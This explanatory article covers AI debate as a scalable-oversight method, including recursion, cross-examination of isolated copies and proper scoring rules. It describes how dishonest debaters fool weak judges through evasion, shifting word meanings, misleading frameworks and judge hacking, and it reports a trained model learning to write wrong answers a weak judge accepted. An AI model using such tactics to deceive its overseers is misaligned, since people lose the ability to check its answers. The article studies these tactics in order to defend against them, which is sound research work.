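# Cross-Examination and Recursive Zoom-In as Defenses in AI Debate

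## Why debate with a weak judge needs rules

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems of equal ability argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit of training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. People can rate a simulated robot's backflip without being able to program one, but they cannot usefully rate an answer whose flaw is too subtle for them to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and continuing this exchange leads naturally to a debate.

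In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from leaving the other's errors unchallenged. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a model repeatedly plays against itself, as Go programs do. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer, because the debates exist to supply the training reward.

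Debate relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and not others. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side sees nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about the beaches or the summer temperatures in Alaska, because the debaters have followed only one line through a huge tree of possible arguments. The outcome is still evidence about the whole tree, because each debater looked for the line most damaging to the other. A debater with a single false step in its case should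 lose, since the opponent will attack that step. But the debate has to stay on that step until the judge can see the error, and the simplest rules do not ensure that it does.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

In 2018 researchers had no AI systems that were clearly better than people at open-ended argument, so they needed a stand-in for the gap between debater and judge. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters more knowledge instead of better reasoning, by letting them see a source that the judge cannot. This setup is called information asymmetry. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested it with people. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a whole science fiction story. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the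 software marked as verbatim. The experimenters assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, whereas in the original game debaters choose what to defend.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers, chosen at random so that it is correct half the time. The judge can question the consultant and decides when to stop. The researchers meant this as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a person also faces one unreliable expert and nobody contradicts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position.

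Judges in the human debates were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which better debaters should do less often. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the researchers found no difference between the two formats.

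Models have since become much better debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, without giving it any text hidden from the judges. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% after, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one set of runs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested human judges on statements about COVID-19, consultancy tended to raise the judges' confidence whether or not they were right.

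Consultancy is, however, an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant must defend something false half the time. In open consultancy, a variant described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the expert chooses which answer to argue for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used this fairer comparison on programming and logic problems, with a critic who could agree or disagree with the proposed solution. Debate still did better in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly because judges endorsed wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and debate made no difference.

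### Why a lay judge accepts a plausible error

A misleading but plausible argument reaches a wrong conclusion through steps that each look acceptable to the judge. It may hide one false step among many true ones, or it may contain no false statements but divide the problem in a way that makes the wrong answer seem to follow. An expert notices because they know roughly how a correct argument would go. A judge without that knowledge has to rely on how fluent and consistent the argument is, and on whether the speaker seems to have answered the objections.

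Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on human debates at OpenAI, described the difficulty to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2021. It is like listening to two physicists discuss a problem you do not understand at all, with each telling you that the other has made a mistake. You cannot work out which alleged mistake to look into by reading closely, because you do not know the physics. The debaters do know which mistake is real, and a good format has to make use of that knowledge.

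Irving and colleagues had already worried about the judge, because people are prone to belief bias, the habit of grading an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need to rebut it with premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They also asked whether a person can check a logical step phrased in unfamiliar terms. They thought this possible when the step is purely formal, but were unsure whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

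*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far presentation alone can move human verdicts. The researchers generated 68 debates about detective puzzles with known culprits. In most of them, they rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a particular bias, using extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing that colours what follows. They applied this treatment equally to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants judged one debate, and verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so they tested rhetoric selected for its effect. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged,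 so nobody in the debate objected to the jargon or the fallacies. The result shows that human judges are easy to sway, but leaves open how much an alert opponent could undo.

Training makes matters worse, because a model that learns from a judge's verdicts also learns the judge's blind spots. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge worked alone, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic, whose reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution, kept the judge reliable for much longer. In preliminary runs, though, the critic's objections grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance, but it also left the critic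 less room to explain its objections.

### The OpenAI experiments of 2019

OpenAI's researchers had found the same need for restrictions seven years earlier, with people playing every role. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on this work from the second half of 2019. They wanted a format that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts they could not check. They observed that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson rewards lazy and incorrect answers, and that training a highly capable model on lay ratings would do the same.

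Each debate had two debaters who knew the physics and a judge who did not. The honest debater argued truthfully for the correct answer, and the dishonest debater argued for a clearly worse one. The researchers took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose short, tricky problems need a careful grasp of concepts and little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The researchers had also tried questions about texts that the judge could see only in extracts. They chose physics partly because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts, which is harder than missing facts. They looked for problems with one clearly right answer that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because, although videos showed what happens, neither debaters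 nor experimenters could find a compelling explanation of why.

At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with two baselines, which were their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The second baseline is close to what researchers later called consultancy. The team worried that these workers hurried through the task, and that judges and debaters needed more interaction, so it brought in better judges who could talk to the debaters. Even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, the debates still did not work reliably. Careless judging therefore could not be the whole explanation, and the team looked for problems in the format.

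It also set a stricter standard, that judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that honesty needs a clear and systematic advantage, and that a high threshold is quicker to check than a small statistical edge over a baseline. The 90% was a target, not a measured result. The team published the failures it observed, with examples and proposed remedies. Barnes told Filan that even "experiments" was a slightly strong word for having people play the game strategically and changing the rules in response. One clear case is enough to show that a loophole exists, but this kind of evidence is a poor guide to how often debaters would use it.

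The later success at New York University is consistent with these failures. Michael and colleagues also let people argue in ordinary prose, and their judges reached 84% accuracy, but their debaters could support a point with a quotation that the judge knew was genuine. Debaters have no such text to quote in a problem about melting ice.

### How dishonest debaters got away

The dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what "the density varying" meant, then added a new question to try to take control of the exchange. Judges found it hard to remember which questions had been answered. To fix this, the team later added cross-examination, which lets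 a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent outside the main debate and quote an evasive reply to the judge.

Dishonest debaters also steered attention away from the weak part of their case. The two sides often repeated slightly different versions of their most compelling points, and the flaw that should have decided the debate got no more scrutiny than anything else. The team introduced recursion to counter this. Each new round is entirely about one disputed claim from the round before, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 follow-up, lists this structured format as the solution to evasiveness in general.

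A third tactic was to impose a misleading framework, in which the dishonest debater broke the problem down in the wrong way and then filled in the pieces with claims that were individually true. The honest debater did worse when it could only attack this argument than when it had made one of its own. The team first responded with a symmetrical format, in which both debaters move at the same time, and each makes a constructive case and attacks the other's. This does not entirely solve the problem, because a debater who must pick one claim to dispute has only true claims to choose from. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round what they called a meta-debate question, about which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater can then make the misleading implication itself the subject of the next round.

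These stricter formats revealed a new problem. The rules held the dishonest debater to a particular claim, but the claim was often ambiguous, and the debater would choose whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

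## Recursion into one disputed claim

Each round of recursion narrows the debate to a smaller disputed claim, until the debaters reach a leaf, a claim small enough for the judge to decide directly.

Adding rounds to an ordinary debate does not have this effect. In the eighth round of a free-text debate about a melting iceberg, the subject is still the iceberg. The dishonest debater can go back to its best point, and the judge has to weigh everything both sides have said. After eight rounds of recursion, the debaters might be arguing only about whether a certain pocket of air lies below the waterline. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to rule on very small claims because they thought comparing the overall strength of two large arguments would get harder for judges as the subject became less familiar.

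Irving and colleagues proved that an idealised debate lets a judge settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, but their simplest rules let the debaters choose whether to stay on the decisive point. Recursion removes that choice because debaters can win a round only with arguments about the claim in that round.

### The format step by step

In Barnes and colleagues' format, each round starts with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. In the first round, the claim and objection are the two rival answers to the question. The debaters write their arguments at the same time, so neither can adapt its case to the other's. Each debater gives two to four supporting claims, which must fit within 250 characters together with the position they support.

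Next, the debaters again write simultaneously, each using up to another 250 characters to object to the other's argument. An objection can attack one supporting claim or the way the claims fit together. Each debater then concedes or challenges each objection they receive. If they concede an objection, it becomes part of their own argument. If they challenge it, they accept that it may decide the whole debate.

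One challenged objection then moves to a new round along with the claim it attacks, and both sides add new supporting claims. A depth limit falls by one each round, and the debate ends when it reaches zero or no challenged objection remains. The judge reads the final round and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. The judge uses earlier rounds only to understand what the words in the final round mean, so a debater who looked much stronger at the start still loses the debate if they lose the final round.

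Barnes and colleagues illustrated the format with prime numbers. The dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. To support its total, the dishonest debater says that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7), and after that they discuss only the numbers up to 10. Next, the dishonest debater says that there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest debater replies that there is one. A judge who could not have counted the primes up to a large number can count these. The dishonest debater can still exploit the word "between", which may or may not include 5, and the team needed cross-examination to prevent this.

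If the debaters have challenged several objections, they have to choose which one to pursue, because the judge would only be guessing, as Barnes told Filan. Barnes and colleagues had not settled on a rule for this choice, so in their tests they let the dishonest debater make it. They meant this as a conservative assumption, since an honest debater who wins when the opponent chooses should also win under a fairer rule.

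The judge is also told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then accept any claim both debaters agree on, ignore most of the argument, and look only at the point in dispute. A debater caught in a clear lie should lose. In real training, however, both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues answered that the judge only has to prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, since honesty is then the best strategy. They conceded that this might not be enough for training to find it, because if the judge rewards only complete honesty, two dishonest debaters gain nothing by becoming slightly less dishonest. They were also unsure how much a judge should infer when a debater concedes an objection.

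By August 2020 the team was looking for people who could break the format. Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for dishonest debaters who knew physics, were very good at deception and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would play against practised honest debaters. Judges saw only the final round and had five minutes, compared with an earlier target of ten minutes for a debate. According to Barnes and Christiano, candidates for judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected people who read carefully but did not know the subject. The team also added a "question-definer", a person with no more physics knowledge than the judge, who told the debaters what the wording of the original problem meant so that they would not spend their rounds arguing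 over definitions.

### One wrong step in 1,024

A long computation shows how much work recursion saves. Suppose a machine runs for 1,024 steps, and call its contents after step *n* "state *n*". Both debaters accept state 0. The dishonest debater gives a wrong final state because it made a mistake at step 700 and computed every later state from the result. The honest debater knows where the mistake is, but the judge has time to check only one step.

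The dishonest debater first has to say what the machine contained halfway through, at state 512. That state is correct, so the honest debater accepts it and disputes the second half. The next midpoint, state 768, comes after the mistake and is wrong, so the honest debater disputes the steps from 512 to 768. State 640 is correct, which leaves 640 to 768, and state 704 is wrong, which leaves 640 to 704. After ten halvings in total, only the step from state 699 to state 700 is left. The judge applies the machine's rule to state 699, gets a different result from the dishonest debater's state 700, and rules for the honest debater.

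At every stage, the disputed stretch begins with a correct state and ends with a wrong one, so it must contain a mistake. The dishonest debater cannot hide the mistake by lying about a midpoint. If it had given a false state 512, the first half would have ended with a wrong state, and the honest debater would have disputed that half instead. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one more halving, and a computation of about a million steps needs 20 halvings.

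A commenter on *AI safety via market making*, a 2020 proposal for a related training method, described a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and must total a long list. One debater states the total and the sums of the two halves. The judge checks that the halves add up to the total, and the opponent disputes whichever half is wrong. The debaters then split that half in the same way, so the debate's length grows with the logarithm of the list's length. According to the commenter, market making would need a transcript as long as the list itself, because the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half of the numbers. In debate, the judge trusts the undisputed half because the opponent would gain by disputing it if it were wrong.

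### What recursion takes for granted

Recursion works in the halving example because the argument splits into parts, a false conclusion implies that some part is false, the honest debater can find that part, and the judge can decide the final subclaim. A computation written out step by step has the first two properties by construction, and the example assumes the other two. Arguments about physics or policy may lack any of the four, and at least one was missing in each of the failures that researchers found later.

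Some knowledge is hard to split into smaller claims. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowing something through step-by-step reasoning and knowing it by generalising from data, and they designed debate to check the first kind. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could follow at every step. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. The model could in principle divide this into claims about how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, and its opponent could dispute one half, but in practice neither debater would remember the data well enough to know which half to dispute.

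An argument can also mislead without any of its parts being false, as in the misleading frameworks that dishonest debaters filled with true claims. A dishonest debater can also shift the meaning of a word so that whichever part the honest debater attacks is true when attacked. Recursion makes this ambiguity worse, because isolating a claim removes the context that would show which meaning the debater needed. Even in a computation, if each state is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can only describe it loosely, and the dishonest debater can reinterpret the description later.

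The most damaging failures occur when the honest debater cannot find the error. In the 1,024-step example, suppose the honest debater knows that the final state is wrong but not where the mistake is. If it chooses a half at random in each of the ten rounds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the faulty step. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and rules for the dishonest debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) pointed out that the original theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater can do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this limitation by dividing an easy problem into parts that are too hard for either side to solve, which produces an obfuscated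 argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by abandoning recursion entirely. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, still considers recursive debate promising because it could let judges settle more complex problems, and has kept recursion in a newer protocol.

Finally, the judge may get the leaf wrong. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial honest arguments for two of their physics problems. Each argument had about 30 claims with less than half of it worked out. At the leaves, the largest disagreement was over whether something was nearly 100% or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim about an unfamiliar subject, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Recursion gives a debater less room for rhetoric, but it also makes the outcome depend on one small verdict. A dishonest debater who controls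 the choice of leaf can pick the one the judge is most likely to get wrong. This is a form of judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

### The repairs of 2020

Barnes and Christiano's update explains the reasoning behind the repairs but doesn't report win rates with and without them, so the case for each repair depends on whether it removes the incentive to use the trick that prompted it.

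A debater can defend a false answer with true claims that don't support it. In the earlier example, an ice cube with an air bubble inside it floats in a glass of water, and the water level stays the same when the cube melts. A dishonest debater who says the level falls can truthfully argue that part of the bubble lies below the waterline and that the air escapes when the ice melts. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the floating cube displaces exactly as much water as it becomes on melting. The earlier rules already allowed objections to an argument's structure, but the meta-debate question raised the issue of whether the claims support the answer in every round. The honest debater can recurse on that question to make the missing fact about meltwater the subject of the next round.

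Applied to the halving example, this repair counts the links between claims as parts of the argument. An argument for a false conclusion must then contain a false claim or a faulty link, as long as its words keep the same meaning throughout.

**Judging which answer is better.** The team also ran into claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so a debater could argue at length over whether the sentence is false or meaningless, and the judge would learn nothing useful. The team therefore replaced claims with questions and answers. Each debater writes several sub-questions and answers them, the opponent can offer a different answer to any of them, and the judge only has to say which answer is better. Asked whether the King of France is bald, a judge can prefer "France has no king" to "yes" without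 deciding whether the original claim is false or meaningless. The change also helps when both answers are imperfect, as most short answers about physics are.

**Choosing where to recurse.** The team considered letting both debaters propose the next subject and picking one of the proposals at random. But whenever the dishonest debater's proposal was picked, it could return the debate to a question already discussed, so the debate might never reach a leaf. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless for training.

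Barnes and Christiano proposed letting debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will do so. If neither will, the debate ends. If one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one of them is picked at random to choose. Suppose that each choice deducts one point and that exposing a false leaf earns 20. In the 1,024-step example, the honest debater loses ten points reaching the faulty step and finishes ten points ahead. A dishonest debater who steers ten times through a sound argument also loses ten points, but finds no error and earns nothing. The deduction has to stay small compared with the reward. With these numbers, a computation of two million steps would need 21 halvings, and the honest debater would lose a point overall by exposing the lie.

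Payments also deal with circular arguments, in which each claim rests on another and none rests on anything the judge can check. In the discussion of *AI safety via market making*, a commenter gave the pair "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8". Each follows from the other, and both are false. The commenter doubted that payments would help, because the honest debater would presumably have to pay to expose the circle. The reply was that the honest debater can simply give a different answer, because the judge trusts a claim only when both debaters accept it. To earn the judge's trust, the dishonest debater would then have to pay to reach a leaf, and a circular argument has none. An honest answer does have leaves, so if the dishonest debater disputes it, the honest debater can profitably pay to reach one. An argument that branches forever fails for the same reason as a circular one. This assumes that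 the honest answer has an argument short enough to finish within the depth limit. Otherwise, neither side can prove anything and the debate ends in a stalemate.

Honest debaters are often uncertain, and simple win-or-lose judging puts them at a disadvantage when they admit it. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater wins whenever the claim turns out to be true, because its figure was closer. That happens 98% of the time, so a model trained to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate.

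Barnes and Christiano replaced the win-or-lose verdict with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. With the logarithmic rule, a debater's score, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better.

| | Claim is true (98%) | Claim is false (2%) | Average |
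|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater, says 98% | ln 0.98 = −0.020 | ln 0.02 = −3.912 | −0.098 |
| Dishonest debater, says 99.99% | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | ln 0.0001 = −9.210 | −0.184 |
| Honest debater's lead | −0.020 | +5.298 | +0.086 |

The dishonest debater still comes out ahead 98% of the time, but only by 0.020 nats. When the claim is false, it falls behind by 5.298 nats, which wipes out its gains from more than 260 true claims. The honest debater's average lead is

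0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.9999) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 0.086 nats.

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is never negative when the honest debater's probabilities are the true ones. However, the honest debater's lead comes entirely from rare events. There is a 36% chance that 50 such claims in a row are all true, and in that case the exaggerating debater is ahead on every one. Training has to cover many claims before the advantage of honesty shows.

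Applying the rule also requires someone to decide whether the claim was true, and in a debate that is again the judge. Suppose the judge catches only one in five false claims and accepts the rest. The honest debater, who says 98%, would still score slightly better than an opponent who says 99.99%, but the best figure to give would now be 99.6%, the probability that the judge accepts the claim. A proper scoring rule rewards debaters for reporting their best prediction of the verdict, which matches the probability that the claim is true only when the judge is reliable.

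**Conditioning on earlier answers.** Giving each claim a separate probability can misrepresent what an honest debater knows. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that claims A and B are both true and together refute the honest answer. The honest debater is sure of its answer for other reasons, so it knows that A and B cannot both be true, but it does not know which is false. If it gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats the two as independent will multiply them and conclude there is a 25% chance that the honest answer is wrong, even though the honest debater believes this chance is zero.

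Under the 2020 rules, when a debater writes a series of questions, both sides must answer each one assuming that the writer's answers to its own earlier questions are correct. The honest debater can then say that A is 50% likely, and that B has no chance of being true if A is. The probability that both are true is zero, as it should be, and the next round can take up the specific question on which the debaters disagree. The rule lets the honest debater say that an argument contains an error without knowing where, but it does not locate the error. If one false claim were hidden among a thousand, equally likely to be any of them, the honest debater could say only that the first was 99.9% likely to be true.

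## Cross-examining isolated copies of the opponent

Recursion commits a dishonest debater to a particular claim, but the debater can still decide later what the claim means. Barnes and colleagues called this the ambiguity problem.

Suppose a debater wants to establish a false conclusion, Y. It argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two reasonable meanings, one that is true but does not imply Y and another that implies Y but is false. If the honest debater disputes X, the dishonest debater says it meant the true version. If the honest debater disputes the step from X to Y, the dishonest debater uses the meaning that implies Y. A judge who rules on only one of these disputes sees a sound defence either way. In ordinary argument this is known as the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold position and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

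The OpenAI team met the problem in its physics debates, on a question about an iceberg that has a large air bubble inside it and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice plus the trapped air or the ice alone, and the argument depends on using both meanings.

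To see why, suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms and the air weighs nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the ice and air together displace 90 litres. Say the bubble accounts for 20 of those litres and the ice for the other 70. Once the air escapes and water fills the hollow, the ice sinks until it displaces 90 litres by itself. The ice's own displacement has risen by 20 litres, but the total is still 90, so the water level stays the same and nothing spills. If the honest debater disputes that displacement increases, the dishonest debater takes "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone. If the honest debater disputes that the increase causes a spill, the dishonest debater takes "the iceberg" to include the air, because an increase in that displacement really would raise the water.

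Barnes and colleagues found other phrases in the same debate just as ambiguous. "The displacement due to the iceberg" might mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger volume that the weight of the ice pushes aside. Even "weight" might mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air buoys the ice up. The judge cannot simply rule against whoever speaks ambiguously, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters per argument will be ambiguous too.

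The honest debater can try to explain the trick to the judge by pointing out that the opponent earlier needed the total displacement to rise and is now defending only a rise in the ice's share. In the team's debates this did not work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly simple concepts. The honest debater can also ask which meaning the opponent intends, which is enough if there are only two. But when a concept takes more text to pin down than the judge has time to read, at least two meanings always remain possible after the clarification, and the dishonest debater can still choose between them.

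### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down every claim they might need and then argue only by citing the list. This proved hopeless, because a debate can go in too many directions and the opponent will look for a question that the list does not cover. Christiano discussed this with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Voss suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what the debater learned later.

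Under the resulting rule, strict cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater whenever that debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. As Barnes and Christiano define it, the copy does not know which branch of the debate the debaters went on to pursue. The copy's answer settles what the statement meant. Barnes explained to Filan that a statement means whatever its writer would have said it meant if asked right after writing it.

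Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published, a debater can ask about any earlier claim, objection or answer to a question. The question and reply can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater may put the same question to about ten copies of the opponent, which cannot communicate with each other, and choose which reply to show the judge. That exchange replaces an argument in the transcript. The rest of the questioning happens outside the debate and takes none of the judge's time. The debater can also question a copy saved just after a reply to find out what the reply meant.

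Isolated copies are easy to create with a language model, which works from the text it receives. Running the same model on the transcript as it stood when a statement was made recreates the debater that made it. If the model reasoned privately before writing, the copy also needs that reasoning, or it may be unable to explain what the statement meant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their definition of cross-examination "quite natural" for language-model debaters. They expect questioning to make debate more powerful because independent copies have to give consistent answers, which may make lying harder.

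A question asked inside the debate lacks this protection. When the honest debater in the free-text iceberg debate asked about ice of uneven density, the opponent had seen the whole exchange, so it could work out which answer would hurt its case, and it stalled. A copy of the opponent saved when it wrote "the iceberg" cannot tell whether the questioner is disputing the increase in displacement or the spill, so it cannot tell whether counting the air as part of the iceberg would be safer.

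Other researchers use "cross-examination" for different arrangements. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) has a debater question the opponent as it was two moves earlier, with the answers visible to the judge. It also gives the questioner tools for inspecting the earlier debater's internal workings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination so that the judge can ask questions too, and either debater can question copies of both debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses "cross-examiner" for a debater who asks no questions. One debater estimates how likely the next bit of a computation is to take a certain value, and the cross-examiner either accepts the estimate or calls it inaccurate and stops the debate.

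Google DeepMind's safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes a version closer to the strict one. At any point, a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the current debate and ask it whether a proposition is true. The answer goes back into the main debate, where the opponent incurs a penalty for contradicting it. The rule targets path-dependent lying, in which a dishonest debater calls a proposition true along one line of argument and false along another.

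Erasing the opponent's memory works well against lies about facts. Suppose a debater is defending a box claimed to produce electricity forever. With its memory erased, it has to say whether such machines are possible without knowing that its argument depends on one. But if its memory is completely erased, the debater cannot explain what it meant by "the iceberg" in a sentence it no longer remembers writing. The questioner has to ask a question that makes sense by itself, such as whether the total volume of displaced water increases when air escapes from floating ice. A copy saved right after the statement still has the statement and everything before it in memory, so the questioner can ask about the debater's own words.

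### Counting the primes

The prime-number debate from Barnes and colleagues shows how the answer to a question determines what the honest debater should dispute. The dishonest debater has claimed that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and the debate has narrowed to its claim that five of them are 10 or less.

Suppose the dishonest debater defends its answer of five by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. Each claim looks correct by itself, since 2, 3 and 5 are in the first range, and 5 and 7 are in the second. The total comes to five only because the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. It can answer a challenge to the upper range's count by listing 5 and 7, and a challenge to the addition by saying that the ranges obviously do not overlap.

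Before writing its objections, the honest debater asks the dishonest one to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The judge does not see this exchange yet. Since 10 is not prime, all that matters is whether the range includes 5.

| Definition of "between 5 and 10" | Primes in the range | Where the argument fails | What the honest debater disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than 5, up to 10 | 7 | The range has one prime, not two | The count |
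| From 5 up to 10 | 5 and 7 | Both counts are right, but 5 is in both ranges | The addition of three and two |

In the published example, the dishonest debater answers that the range starts above 5. The honest debater disputes the count, and the final round is about whether that range contains one prime or two. The honest debater shows the judge the definition next to its objection, so the judge only has to look at the numbers from 6 to 10. The dishonest debater could try to defend its count by including 5 in the upper range instead of the lower one, but the lower range would then contain only 2 and 3, making the claim of three primes false.

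### Consistent, inconsistent and evasive answers

The general argument for cross-examination covers every way a dishonest debater might respond. If its copies answer consistently, their answers fix a meaning under which some part of its argument is false, and the honest debater disputes that part. If they contradict each other, the honest debater quotes the contradiction. If they evade the question, the honest debater quotes the evasion as soon as the dishonest debater tries to use the claim.

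Barnes and colleagues worked through the iceberg example this way. The honest debater asks the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice. If most answer that it covers only the ice, the debater disputes the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If most include the air, the debater disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If they reject both answers, the debater rephrases the question to address their objection and, if they still refuse, shows the judge the refusal.

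A consistent answer helps only if the honest debater can tell which part of the argument the answer makes false. That is easy in both of these examples, but harder in the 1,024-step computation when each state is a million bits long. The judge cannot read a state that long, so the dishonest debater describes the midpoint loosely. A huge number of exact states may fit the description. Some follow from the starting state and others lead to the claimed final state, but none does both. The dishonest debater can therefore pick a midpoint that fits the description and makes whichever half the honest debater disputes correct.

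Cross-examination removes this freedom. The honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent, saved at the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state. If the copies have a definite state for every step, this has the same effect as making the dishonest debater write down all the states at the start. The honest debater can halve the computation as before until one faulty step remains, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits to make the step look correct, the honest debater asks the copies for that bit and shows the judge the mismatch. In theory, this lets debate settle harder problems than recursion alone can. But the honest debater must still know where the faulty step is. If neither side can find the error, a dishonest debater can answer every question consistently and win.

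How often questioning exposes an inconsistent debater depends on how the copies divide. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question at random, the probability that ten answers all agree is

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512,

so the honest debater will almost certainly obtain a contradiction. If each copy has a 10% chance of giving the less convenient answer, the probability of getting at least one such answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

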